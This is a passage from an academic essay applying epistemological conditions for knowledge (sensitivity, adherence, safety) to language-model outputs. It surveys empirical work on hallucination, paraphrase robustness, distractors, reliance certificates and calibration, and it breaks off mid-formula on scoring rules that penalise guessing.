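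## Whether the output tracks the facts

A success rate describes many answers at once. To judge a single answer, one can ask what the system would have produced if the facts had been different. The same test distinguishes a working thermometer from a stuck one that happens to show the right temperature. Several theories of knowledge state this idea as exact conditions on beliefs, and with small changes those conditions also apply to outputs.

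### Sensitivity, adherence and safety

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that someone who knows that P has a true belief that P, wouldn't believe P if it were false, and would believe P if it were true. According to *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology*, Nozick called the last two conditions variation and adherence, and said that a belief that meets both "tracks" the truth. Philosophers now usually call the variation condition "sensitivity".

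Adherence can look redundant, because P is already true. But it also covers situations that differ slightly from the actual one while P stays true. A model that guesses 1932 for the Sydney Harbour Bridge fails it, because the program could easily have picked another year. (Asking again, or in other words, is one way to test for this.)

Philosophers state such conditions in terms of possible worlds, which are ways things could have been, ordered by their similarity to the actual world. Nozick's full definition, quoted in Melchior (2021), covers the nearest worlds where P is false and the nearest where P is true, counting only worlds where the person uses the same method she actually used.

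Ernest Sosa (1999) reversed the sensitivity condition to require that if someone were to believe P, P would be true. Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), wrote that someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". Both are versions of the safety condition. Duncan Pritchard's version allows a few errors in the less similar cases but none in the most similar ones, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains.

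In the table, ¬ means "not", B(P) means the person believes P, and O(P) means the system outputs P. X □→ Y means "if X were true, Y would be true".

| Condition | For a belief | For an output | The output version in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | ¬P □→ ¬B(P) | ¬P □→ ¬O(P) | If P were false and the system answered by the same method, it wouldn't output P |
| Adherence | P □→ B(P) | P □→ O(P) | If P were true and the system answered by the same method, it would output P |
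| Safety | B(P) □→ P | O(P) □→ P | In situations close to the actual one, whenever the system outputs P by the same method, P is true |

Safety and sensitivity are different claims, though they look like the same claim read in opposite directions, because conditionals of this kind can't simply be reversed. In David Lewis's example, suppose Olga would still have gone to a party if Boris had gone. It doesn't follow that Boris would have stayed away if Olga had stayed away, because her absence might have led him to go.

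The difference between sensitivity and safety matters for an AI system that reads web pages. Suppose a model opens a city's website and outputs two true sentences, "This page is the city's website" and "This page is not a perfect forgery of the city's website". The first is sensitive, because if the page hadn't been the city's website, it would most likely have been a site that looks different, and the model wouldn't have output that sentence. The second isn't sensitive, because the model would have output it even if the page had been a perfect forgery. On Nozick's theory, one can know the first sentence and know that the second follows from it, yet not know the second. Nozick accepted results like this, but most philosophers find them hard to accept. Both sentences can be safe if perfect forgeries are remote enough from the actual situation, which is a large part of why many philosophers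 moved from sensitivity to safety.

### Grandmothers, barns and lottery tickets

Nozick restricted his conditions to a fixed method because of a case about a grandmother. Her grandson visits, and she sees that he is well. If he had been ill or dead, the family would have told her that he was well to spare her feelings. So she would have believed he was well even if he wasn't, although she plainly knows it from seeing him. Holding the method fixed means asking what she would believe if he were ill and she saw him. She would notice that he was ill, so her belief is sensitive.

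The same thing can happen to a model with a search tool. Suppose it reads on the city's website that Anna Berg is the mayor, and answers correctly. If the mayor had changed, the site would have been down for an update, and the model would still have named Berg, from its parametric memory. That doesn't count against the answer it actually gave, because that answer came from reading the page.

Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, shows that it matters where the sensitivity condition mentions the method. Nozick puts it in the "if" part, so we consider a world where the grandson is ill and the grandmother looks at him. Other philosophers put it in the "then" part, so we consider the nearest world where he is ill and check only whether she believes by looking that he is well. Suppose her eyesight is too poor to tell ill people from healthy ones,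 so her belief is true by luck. Nozick's wording correctly classes the belief as insensitive, but the other wording lets it pass merely because the family would have kept the ill grandson away from her and she would have used another method. A model that has the right page in front of it but always prints the name it remembers is like this grandmother. Testers can check for this by editing the page and seeing whether the answer changes.

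In Alvin Goldman's fake-barn case (1976), a driver is in an area full of façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes there is a barn in the field. Many people hesitate to say he knows this. His belief is sensitive if the field would otherwise have been empty, but not if the landowner would have put up a façade instead, since the driver would then still have believed there was a barn. It seems odd for his knowledge to depend on what would have been there instead.

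Safety rules out the driver's belief more directly, since he could easily have looked at a façade and been wrong. But the result depends on how the belief is worded. If he thinks "that is a barn", his belief is about one particular building, which is a barn in every close situation, so the belief counts as safe on Sosa's version. Williamson and Pritchard can still count it as unsafe because they also consider errors about other things, and the driver could easily have thought "that is a barn" about a façade.

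Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that generative AI could create real cases like this one. If enough of the photographs on a social network are fabricated, someone who sees a genuine one there can't know it is genuine without further evidence. A model that searches a web full of invented pages and happens to find an accurate one is in the same position as the driver, even if it reads the page perfectly.

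In the lottery case, Suzy believes that her ticket has lost because the odds of winning are tiny. She is right, but most people deny that she knows it before she sees the result. She doesn't know it under the sensitivity condition either, because she would have believed the same thing if the ticket had won. Medical classifiers can have the same defect. Vandenburgh notes that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely detects it will be right about most patients, whether or not its output has anything to do with the disease. When such a model clears a healthy patient, it is correct, but it would probably have cleared her even if she had been ill.

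The ticket is a harder case for safety, because Suzy's reasoning would be right in almost every possible draw. Pritchard replies that a possible world can be close even if it is improbable. The ticket could have won with only a few balls falling differently and everything else staying the same, so a world where it wins is close and her belief is unsafe. He says her belief is safe if she reads the result in a newspaper, even though misprints may be more common than lottery wins, because a misprint would have had to get past several editors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this works, since a glitch in one typesetting machine may be a smaller change than seven balls landing elsewhere.

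Williamson also separates safety from probability, and both have a strong reason to. Almost any belief about the future has some chance of being false. If every such chance counted as a close possibility, people would know almost nothing about next week.

Sensitivity also has trouble with ordinary predictions, as a case from Sosa shows. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute that has never failed, and soon believes that the bag is in the basement. He seems to know this, but he would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged. Under the safety condition, his belief can still count as knowledge, as long as a snag is not a close possibility. Zhao concludes that sensitivity fails as a general condition under either placement of the method, because Nozick's wording denies that Ernie knows and the alternative counts the grandmother with poor eyesight as knowing.

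| Case | Usual judgement | Sensitivity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother sees her grandson | Knows | Met if the method is fixed | Met |
| Grandmother with poor eyesight | Doesn't know | Not met on Nozick's wording, met on the alternative | Not met if he could easily have been ill |
| Driver among façades | Disputed, usually doesn't know | Depends on what would have replaced the barn | Not met, except on Sosa's version for "that is a barn" |
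| Losing ticket, from the odds | Doesn't know | Not met | Not met, on Pritchard's account of closeness |
| Losing ticket, from the newspaper | Knows | Met | Met, on Pritchard's account of closeness |
| Rubbish chute | Knows | Not met on Nozick's wording | Met if a snag is not close |

Holding the method fixed also brings back the generality problem, since someone has to decide how narrowly to describe the method. *Sensitivity theory and the individuation of belief-formation methods* argues that no single choice suits both of Nozick's conditions, because sensitivity needs narrow descriptions and adherence needs broad ones.

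### Facts that change after training

With trained models, "if the fact had been different" can mean two things. Suppose, in the mayor example, that the model has no search tool, its training texts end in January, and Berg beat Tomas Lind in an election two years ago. In May a user asks who the mayor is, and the model correctly answers "Berg" from parametric memory. In June Berg resigns and Lind takes over. In July the model, which nobody has retrained, still answers "Berg".

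The July answer is false, so the harder question is whether the model would have said "Berg" in May if Berg had not been mayor.

- Suppose the history had been different and Lind had won the election. Two years of newspaper articles would have called him the mayor, the model would have trained on them, and it would have answered "Lind". On this reading the May answer is sensitive.
- Suppose instead that Berg had resigned in April. The training texts would have been the same, and so would the weights, and the model would have answered "Berg". On this reading the May answer is insensitive.

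Philosophers usually evaluate such conditionals by keeping the past as it actually was for as long as possible, so the nearest world where Berg isn't mayor in May is probably one where she resigned in April. A model without a search tool therefore fails the sensitivity condition for most facts that can change after its training, even those that haven't changed.

The bridge date is different because no event after training could have made it false that the bridge opened in 1932. It would have been false only if the bridge had opened in another year, and then the training texts would have given that year. So recall can be sensitive to settled history, provided that the method includes the training. If we define the method as running these exact weights, and hold the weights fixed while imagining a different past, the model would have printed 1932 whatever had happened in Sydney, and no recalled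 answer could ever be sensitive. That definition is too narrow. We would make the same mistake if we tested a person's memory of a date by imagining a different past and leaving her brain as it is.

The model's answer about Berg can be safe even though it is insensitive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that worlds with a somewhat different past can count as close for safety, but what matters is whether Berg could easily have left office by May. The answer was safe if she was popular and in the middle of her term, but not if the council had been trying to remove her since March. The longer the model runs without new information, the more chances its answer has had to go out of date. The name of a country's capital may stay safe for decades, and the name of a football club's manager for a few months. Safety therefore seems a better guide to how much to trust a model's memory than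 sensitivity, which every such answer lacks.

### Inherited and live constraint

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) builds a theory on a closely related distinction. Reynolds calls an output answerable to a fact if a mismatch between the two can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. The system includes everything active for the task, such as the model, its prompt, search tools, sensors and human reviewers.

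Some answerability is inherited, or "derivative" in his terms. Journalists and readers correct mistakes about who the mayor is, the corrected texts go into the training data, and the corrections affect the model's answers. Training on human texts isn't enough for this. A model trained on propaganda also inherits corrections, but the propagandists made them to influence an audience, not for accuracy. Training on people's ratings has a similar weakness unless the raters have checked the facts.

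Live answerability requires a current route by which a new mismatch between the output and the facts can affect the output. A model that answers from its weights alone has no such route, so the news of Berg's resignation can't change what it prints. Even very good training doesn't provide one. When developers train a model with a program that checks its sums, the program detects and corrects errors only during training, and the model keeps only the improvements it inherits from that process.

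A live source still may not lead to a correction. Reynolds reserves the term "corrective control" for systems that can detect and repair a new error, and he gives five features that they need. Applied to a model that drafts "Berg" after the resignation, they come to this:

- Target access: news of the resignation reaches the system, perhaps through the city's website.
- Detectability: the system can register that the website and the draft disagree.
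- Independence of the check: the website doesn't merely repeat the model's own mistake, as it might if someone had used the model to write it.
- Attribution: the disagreement is specific enough to show that the name is what needs changing.
- Effective uptake: the system can change the answer in time.

All five features have to be present along one connected path. Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer whose monitor compares it with a separate standard and correctly raises an alarm when it drifts. If everyone ignores the alarms, the first four features are present but the last is missing. Control can also be short-lived. A user who corrects a chatbot may get better answers for the rest of the conversation, but the next user will get the old error unless the system saves the correction and loads it later.

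Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick. He wants to explain why systems succeed at some tasks and fail at others, not to propose conditions for knowledge, so his account can be tested experimentally. If he is right, a new source should help only with tasks that need it. Image input, for instance, should help a model recognize objects more than it helps with calibrated measurement.

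One proposed experiment uses medical questions. Some ask for recommendations found in guidelines, and others depend on a current measurement of a particular patient. Testers would give a system a search tool, a measurement tool, both or neither. Search should mainly help with the guideline questions, and measurement with the patient questions. If the testers confirmed that everything was working and search alone still helped equally with both kinds of question, that would count against his distinctions.

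But passing would do little to confirm them. As Reynolds acknowledges, a simpler theory also predicts that a system does better when it has more of the information a task needs. He therefore proposes a harder test, in which researchers would fix his classification and the rival measures of information in advance, then use each to predict results for new combinations of tools and tasks. If a rival predicted them equally well without later adjustments, he could no longer claim that his account is useful for prediction. The rivals have to be fixed in advance because otherwise someone could redefine "information" afterwards to make the simpler theory fit every result.

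Another test would compare two checkers of a system's answers, one from the same model family as the system and one trained separately. The testers would match the checkers for the information they receive, their accuracy on their own, and how the system revises its answers. Reynolds predicts that the checker that repeats the system's errors less often will be more useful. A theory based only on the amount of information supplied predicts no difference, although one that also counts overlapping errors could predict it.

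Reynolds's account is a proposal that still needs these tests. He describes trial runs of the analysis on simulated data, but agrees that such data can't support the theory, because whoever writes the simulation decides what the data will contain. The basic contrast between inherited and live constraint needs less support, because it follows from the fact that events after training don't change a model's weights.

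### Theorems and other necessary truths

Mathematical facts can't go out of date, so a model doesn't need live access to them, but they make sensitivity too easy to satisfy. An output is sensitive if the model wouldn't have given it had it been false. But 42 × 17 is 714 in every possible world, so it couldn't have been false, and on the standard treatment a conditional with an impossible "if" part is automatically true. Every true theorem a model outputs is therefore sensitive, including one it hit on by chance. Nozick admitted that sensitivity can't serve as a condition on knowledge of necessary truths.

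Sosa's version of safety has the same defect. If P can't be false, then P is true in every close situation where the system outputs it, however the system produced it.

Adherence does better, because it requires that the system would output P again. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. She ends up believing the first, which is true, but she could just as easily have believed the second instead, so she fails adherence. But a bad method can also be consistent. A model that answered "714" to every multiplication problem would always get 42 × 17 right, and would pass sensitivity, adherence and Sosa's safety.

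Pritchard and Williamson exclude that model by considering neighboring claims. Pritchard requires that the same method not lead easily to a false belief about something else. Williamson also considers claims similar to P that one reaches in a similar way. The model that always prints "714" fails because 43 × 17 is 731 and 42 × 18 is 756. The person with the coin also fails, because her method could have given her the false claim about 32 ÷ 0.67.

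For a theorem, one could change a condition so that the statement becomes false, then ask the model whether the altered version holds. A model that affirms both versions got the original right by an unsafe method. Choosing the neighboring questions fairly is difficult. Someone who reads 42 × 17 in a printed multiplication table knows the answer, even if the table stops there and she can't multiply. Her neighboring questions are the other entries in the table, not all multiplication problems. Similarly, a model that reliably recalls well-known theorems may have warrant for one of them even if it can't judge an altered version. That warrant comes from recall, so it is no reason to expect that the model can prove anything.

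### Shortcuts and close situations

Jonathan Vandenburgh applies the safety condition to machine learning. He argues that people should trust a model's outputs without further inquiry only if they are in a position to know that the outputs are correct, and that a high success rate isn't enough to put them in that position.

His main example is a model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays, which DeGrave and colleagues studied in 2021. The X-rays of patients with and without Covid came from different collections, and the model learned to tell the collections apart, partly by how much space there was above the patient's shoulders. It did well in testing. To find out what it relied on, DeGrave and colleagues made images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and the model did worse on them. So even when the model correctly diagnoses Covid, its output may be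 unsafe, because it might have diagnosed Covid in a healthy patient positioned the same way.

A shortcut can be unsafe even if it rarely causes errors. Suppose a model distinguishes gulls from warblers by whether the picture contains water. Gulls are usually near water, so the model is usually right. Vandenburgh's test is to keep the water and swap the gull for a warbler. If the model still outputs "gull", its correct answer about the original picture was unsafe.

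Using an irrelevant feature doesn't always make an output unsafe, though. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too, calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 if z is greater than 0.5. If x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3, and if x is 0, z is 0. The irrelevant y affects the calculation but can never change the answer. Someone who inspected the model would see that it uses y and might reject it, although its outputs are always true. So evidence that a model uses the wrong features is a reason for suspicion, not proof of bad outputs.

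Safety also depends on where people use the model. Suppose a detector separates Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. It may be reliable and safe in a hospital without SARS patients, but in a hospital with many of them, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been one with SARS who got the same result. The model is the same in both hospitals, just as the driver's eyes are the same in a landscape without façades. The distribution shifts described in the previous section can therefore remove warrant from a correct answer by making it unsafe.

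A model can meet the safety condition even if some possible attacks would fool it. For example, researchers can make some image classifiers change their answer by altering a single pixel. People can similarly mistake a painted mule for a zebra, but visitors to an honest zoo still know that they are looking at zebras. On Vandenburgh's view, the condition depends on whether such attacks are likely where the model is in use.

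All these verdicts depend on which situations count as close, and nobody has given a general rule for that. Vandenburgh shows that closeness can't be measured by the distance computer scientists calculate between two images, for example by comparing their pixels. If a patient stands a few centimeters to the left, most of the pixels change, although the situation is almost the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, the two images are identical, but the situation is a distant one because a lot would have to happen to bring it about. Vandenburgh leaves a formal definition of closeness for future work.

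He does suggest that a situation is close if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. This works well for the SARS patients, but probability can't be the whole answer if Pritchard is right about the lottery. A threshold of one in a thousand would exclude the situation in which Suzy's ticket wins, so her belief that she lost would be safe. A threshold low enough to include that situation would also include ordinary misprints, so nobody could learn the result from a newspaper.

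Williamson doesn't think a definition is available. He holds that we decide whether two cases are similar partly by asking whether the person knows, and *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012) observes that this makes "similarity" a technical term in his work. This doesn't matter for describing the structure of knowledge, but it is a serious problem for finding out whether a model's output is warranted, because we would have to answer that question before we could apply the test.

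In practice, testers can choose the situations in advance, as Reynolds recommends for his own experiments. They might decide that an X-ray model has to give correct diagnoses when patients stand differently, when the hospital uses another machine and when one patient in twenty has SARS. They can then measure the model's success rate across these variations. Whether that rate shows that a diagnosis is safe depends on how well the testers know the hospital.

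## Telling a known answer from a guess

To find out whether a diagnosis is safe, testers need patients, machines and scans that they can vary. Someone with only a chat window can't arrange that, but she can test the model's answer without knowing the right one by repeating the question, rewording it, adding something irrelevant to it, or asking the model how sure it is.

### Asking again

Asking the same question twice can produce different answers, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

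Suppose a model puts 60% of its probability on 1932 as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and spreads the rest over nearby years. At temperature 1, three runs would all give 1932 about 22% of the time (0.6³), so three matching answers are weak evidence that the model isn't guessing. Ten runs would all give 1932 only 0.6% of the time, compared with 74% if the model had put 97% on 1932.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in the autumn. Each answer on its own looks like a remembered date, but the differences between them suggest that the model was guessing.

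Models tend to guess birthdays because birthdays follow no pattern and can't be worked out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on the resulting error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training texts appear exactly once, we should expect a model that has only been pre-trained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the texts contain no mistakes.

Asking again tests adherence, but it doesn't catch a common misconception. Many books and articles have made the false claim that Einstein failed mathematics at school, and a model that learned it from them could repeat it in every run. The most frequent answer can also be wrong when the runs disagree. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the correct answer is 1.

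### Changing the wording

A model may give the same answer every time to one form of a question and a different answer to another form. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in three small open-weight models. They asked each general-knowledge question six times, once using the most likely token at each step and five times sampling at temperature 0.5. On TriviaQA, one of their two question sets, the models were right all six times on about 66% of the questions and never right on about 30%. In both sets, the models gave a mix of right and wrong answers to fewer than 6% of the questions.

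They then took the questions that a model had answered correctly all six times and put them under different prompts, some of which simply asked for accurate, fact-based responses. The models now got between 3.7% and 13.9% of these questions wrong, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had given the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked it to be truthful. Some of the errors may have come from another difference between the prompts, because the original ones contained three sample questions with answers and the new ones contained only one.

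Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, started from wrong answers and asked whether any equivalent wording would recover the right one. They used factual questions from TriviaQA and another set, SimpleQA, with two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each question had up to 30 paraphrases that added no hints, and the researchers also varied the instructions and the sampling settings. They sorted the questions that a model had first failed to answer correctly into three classes:

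- semantic illusions, for which at least one version got the right answer
- expressed uncertainty, for which no version got the right answer but the model said at least once that it was unsure
- confabulations, for which every version got a wrong answer and the model never expressed doubt.

| Instructions, with ten paraphrases | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty | Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|
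| Give only an answer | 62% | 2% | 36% |
| The same, plus one that invites "I don't know" | 64% | 32% | 4% |

In more than three-fifths of the failures, another version of the question got a correct answer. Allowing "I don't know" as a response hardly changed that share, but it turned most of the confabulations into admissions of uncertainty.

This is also a reason to doubt some correct answers. For a typical question in the first class, about 17% of the paraphrases got the right answer from Gemma and 13% from Llama. A user who happened to choose one of those wordings would get a correct answer without knowing that most other wordings would have produced a wrong one.

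Kim and colleagues treat a single correct answer as evidence that the model has the relevant knowledge and can reach it. This standard is generous, because a model that is only guessing will eventually be right if it gets enough chances. If each guess had a 5% chance of being right and the guesses were independent, at least one of 30 would be right 79% of the time. Answers to paraphrases aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower. A stricter test would require the right answer under most wordings. The researchers acknowledge that their classes depend on which wordings they try. Trying more wordings can move a question from confabulation to semantic illusion, but it can't move one in the other direction.

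They also tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting false answers. Methods based on the doubt expressed in a model's words were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations. Methods that compare repeated answers were best at correcting semantic illusions. For detecting confabulations, the best uncertainty signals came from inside the model. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", seven detectors that rely on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the remaining confabulations. The model repeats these errors under every wording and expresses no doubt, so someone outside the model has little evidence that they are wrong.

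### Adding something irrelevant

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Each problem had four versions, with or without a red herring (a passage that looks relevant but doesn't affect the solution) and with or without a request for an explanation. The median problem had 226 words and the median red herring had 37. The models answered every version five times at temperature 0, in separate calls, and another model graded the 45,402 usable responses.

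Without the red herring, the models got 58.7% of answers right. The red herring lowered this by 12.3 percentage points, a net loss of about one correct answer in five. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not detectably reduce the loss from the red herring. Models that reason at length by default lost 11.4 points and models without a mode for this lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

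The red herring changes neither the answer nor the economics that leads to it, so a model that had worked out the answer from the stated conditions should have been able to do so again. Many of the correct answers to the clean problems must therefore have depended on there being no distractions. It may be reasonable for a model to try to use the extra detail, since people usually mention things because they matter, but it was still supposed to check whether that detail affects the solution.

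Asking again would not have revealed the problem. Akimitsu scored consistency by how often the answer changed over the five runs, with 1 meaning no changes. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the average score was 0.878 without the red herring and 0.869 with it. Within that average, models that reason by default became slightly less consistent with the red herring, while models without a reasoning mode became slightly more consistent, so they were repeating answers that the red herring had made wrong.

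The "more confident" in the title goes further than the evidence. Akimitsu had the models rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10, in separate calls and without solving it, but didn't ask how sure they were of their answers. On average, they rated the versions with red herrings 0.18 points easier. If the red herrings had no effect on the ratings, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time. The ratings give no sign that the models found these versions harder.

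A model can also pass this test for bad reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model the red herrings didn't hurt, but its overall accuracy was just average. And a model that has memorized a false answer may still give it when an extra paragraph is added.

### The reliance certificate

Many questions people ask chatbots have no answer key. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose a "reliance certificate" for such cases, which combines repeating and rewording the question with changing the situation it is about. They apply it to recommendations between two options. They define a recommendation's "epistemic warrant" as the range of circumstances in which it has support, which isn't quite the same as whether the process behind it responds to evidence.

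The certificate has four tiers of tests. In their example, the original question concerns managers.

| Tier | What the tester changes | Who the question is about | Level if the recommendation first changes here |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, the model just answers again | Managers | No Warrant |
| T1 | The wording or the order of the options | Managers | No Warrant |
| T2 | The situation, to a narrower one | HR managers | Conditional Warrant |
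| T3 | The situation, to a broader or related one | Employees, or HR employees | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that never changes gets Strong Warrant. A single change fails a tier, and passing a later tier can't make up for it. Some T1 tests replace "which is better?" with "which is worse?", and the model passes these by naming the option it didn't recommend.

Failing T2 isn't necessarily a fault, because a laptop may be better for college students in general while a tablet is better for some particular group of them. Under Conditional Warrant, the user should find out which case applies before acting. Under Basic Warrant, she should check before extending the advice to other people.

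To test the certificate, Vardi and Sedoc wrote 100 questions on 22 everyday and professional topics. For each question, Claude Haiku 4.5 generated about four rewordings, eight narrower situations and eight broader or related ones. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered the questions and their variations. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, got No Warrant on 25 of the 100 questions and Strong Warrant on 36. Llama 3.1 8B got No Warrant on 81.

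Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc checked whether the certificate behaves as a measure of warrant should. They first asked 18 people to compare 24 of the variations with the original questions. For 23 of the 24 variations, a majority agreed that the variation fit its tier (equivalent, narrower, or broader/related).

Another check used 40 more questions in ten sets of four, with one question for each level. The levels were fixed before any model saw the questions. Subject experts wrote five of the sets and reviewed the other five. The certificate's average level followed the experts' order in all six models tested, and the trend was statistically significant in five of them. Whenever the experts had named a better option and the model got past T1, the model had recommended that option.

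Single certificates were much less accurate than these averages suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the six models, and its certificates matched the experts' level exactly on 60% of the questions. GPT-4.1 nano's matched on 30%, only slightly more than the 25% it would have matched by giving No Warrant to every question.

### Human agreement as a substitute for an answer key

The last main check compared the certificates with the opinions of 63 people, who between them gave about 21 answers to each of the 100 questions. If n₁ people chose one option and n₂ chose the other, the measure of consensus is

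c = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

so an even split gives 0 and unanimity gives 1. Higher certificate levels went with greater consensus in all seven models. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of them. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.15, which could be chance. The relationship survived when Vardi and Sedoc allowed for how long people took to answer, so it wasn't simply that hard questions divide people and unsettle models. Most of the relationship came from the early tiers, and T3 added no significant information for any model.

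Vardi and Sedoc use consensus because people fill in a vague question differently. Asked about laptops and tablets for college students, one person may think of an engineering student she knows and another of his own child in high school. If the same option is better in both cases, the two should still agree. Vardi and Sedoc don't claim that the majority is right, and they expect only a loose connection.

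That is a sensible argument, but people can also disagree because they don't know the facts. Vardi and Sedoc tried to exclude questions with readily checkable answers, yet one asks whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact per unit of energy. The respondents split 14 to 8. The evidence that coal does more damage is strong, and five of the seven models got Basic Warrant for their answer. The low consensus counts against the certificate, even though the respondents may have disagreed because they hadn't read the evidence.

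Agreement can also be misleading. Language models learn from what people write, so a widespread prejudice, such as one about which of two applicants looks more like a leader, could produce both a stable recommendation and a nearly unanimous panel. The correlation would look just as good as if both had followed the evidence. The levels set by experts are a better check, because an expert can ask about the grounds for a recommendation, but 40 questions is a small sample. One could also run the certificate on questions with known answers and see whether higher levels go with more correct answers.

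A deeper limitation is that the certificate mostly rewards a model for keeping the same answer, whereas a process that responds to evidence has to change its answer when the evidence calls for it. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could get Strong Warrant for everything, and that testing too few variations can only make warrant look stronger than it is. Swapping "better" for "worse" catches a model that always prints the same word, but not one with a fixed preference. A further tier could include situations in which the model clearly should not recommend its usual option. If a model still recommends laptops for students at a college that bans them, there is less reason to think its recommendation for students in general reflects judgment rather than habit.

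### Stated confidence and calibration

The remaining signal is the model's stated confidence. This confidence is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers given with confidence p are correct. The figures below are invented.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 52 | 52% | 2 points |
| 70% | 100 | 69 | 69% | 1 point |
| 90% | 100 | 72 | 72% | 18 points |

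This model is close to calibrated at 50% and 70% but overconfident at 90%. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level, is 7 points.

Calibration alone doesn't separate known answers from guesses. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says "60%" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. To be useful for that, its confidence has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that the model is less confident in a randomly chosen wrong answer than in a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the model is always less confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

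Some of the confidence scores that models report are hard to read as probabilities. Vardi and Sedoc asked models for their confidence from 0 to 100 after each recommendation. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between Spanish and Russian as the more useful language to learn and reported 45% confidence. With only two options, anyone less than 50% sure of one should pick the other, yet that recommendation passed every tier. Two other models reported 100% confidence about whether a musician does better to sell out a 100-seat venue or to sell 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat one, and both failed T0 and T1.

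Most users never ask a model for a confidence score, so they see only whether it hedges unprompted. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five open-weight models and 142 factual questions, each asked in a complete version and in one that omitted its subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", with the same answer key. The models ran at temperature 0, and two raters coded whether each answer was correct and how much doubt its wording expressed.

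When the key information was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time and answered the rest. The error rate among their answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Across both forms, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The raters also counted plain statements and milder words such as "likely" as unhedged, so an unhedged answer wasn't necessarily emphatic. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging predicted errors only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.56. Hedging therefore identifies some guesses, but an unhedged answer could easily be a guess too.

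Correct answers made up 31.8% of the responses to the incomplete questions, and only 16.4% of those correct answers came with a hedge. Not all of them were lucky, since some of the shortened questions still contained good clues. But a model that answers "Apache" without being told which chief the question is about has guessed which chief the questioner had in mind. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions, right and wrong, stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing.

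Confidence ratings that are informative under one set of conditions may be misleading under another. On Akimitsu's clean problems, the models were right 67% of the time in the quarter they rated easiest and 38% in the quarter they rated hardest, so the ratings carried some information. On problems with red herrings, accuracy in the quarter rated easiest fell to 49%. A user who had learned from the clean problems how far to trust an "easy" rating would have overestimated the models' accuracy on these.

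A model can hold one claim more firmly than another even when it gives both the same probability. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used the internal states of 12 models to estimate how well each belief survives alongside the other things the model doesn't reject. They compared beliefs of equal probability in three subject areas. In 83.3% of model-area combinations, the less stable beliefs shifted more when a user repeatedly challenged them. The estimate requires access to the model's internals, but anyone can challenge an answer. If the model gives way, however, that doesn't necessarily show that its belief was unstable, because a model trained on human ratings may have learned to agree with the user.

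### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks encourage models to guess and to present their guesses as known answers. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose two models have the same knowledge, but one answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The one that guesses will score higher, so developers who train and choose models by these scores will favor it.

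Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t with the question and set the penalty to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

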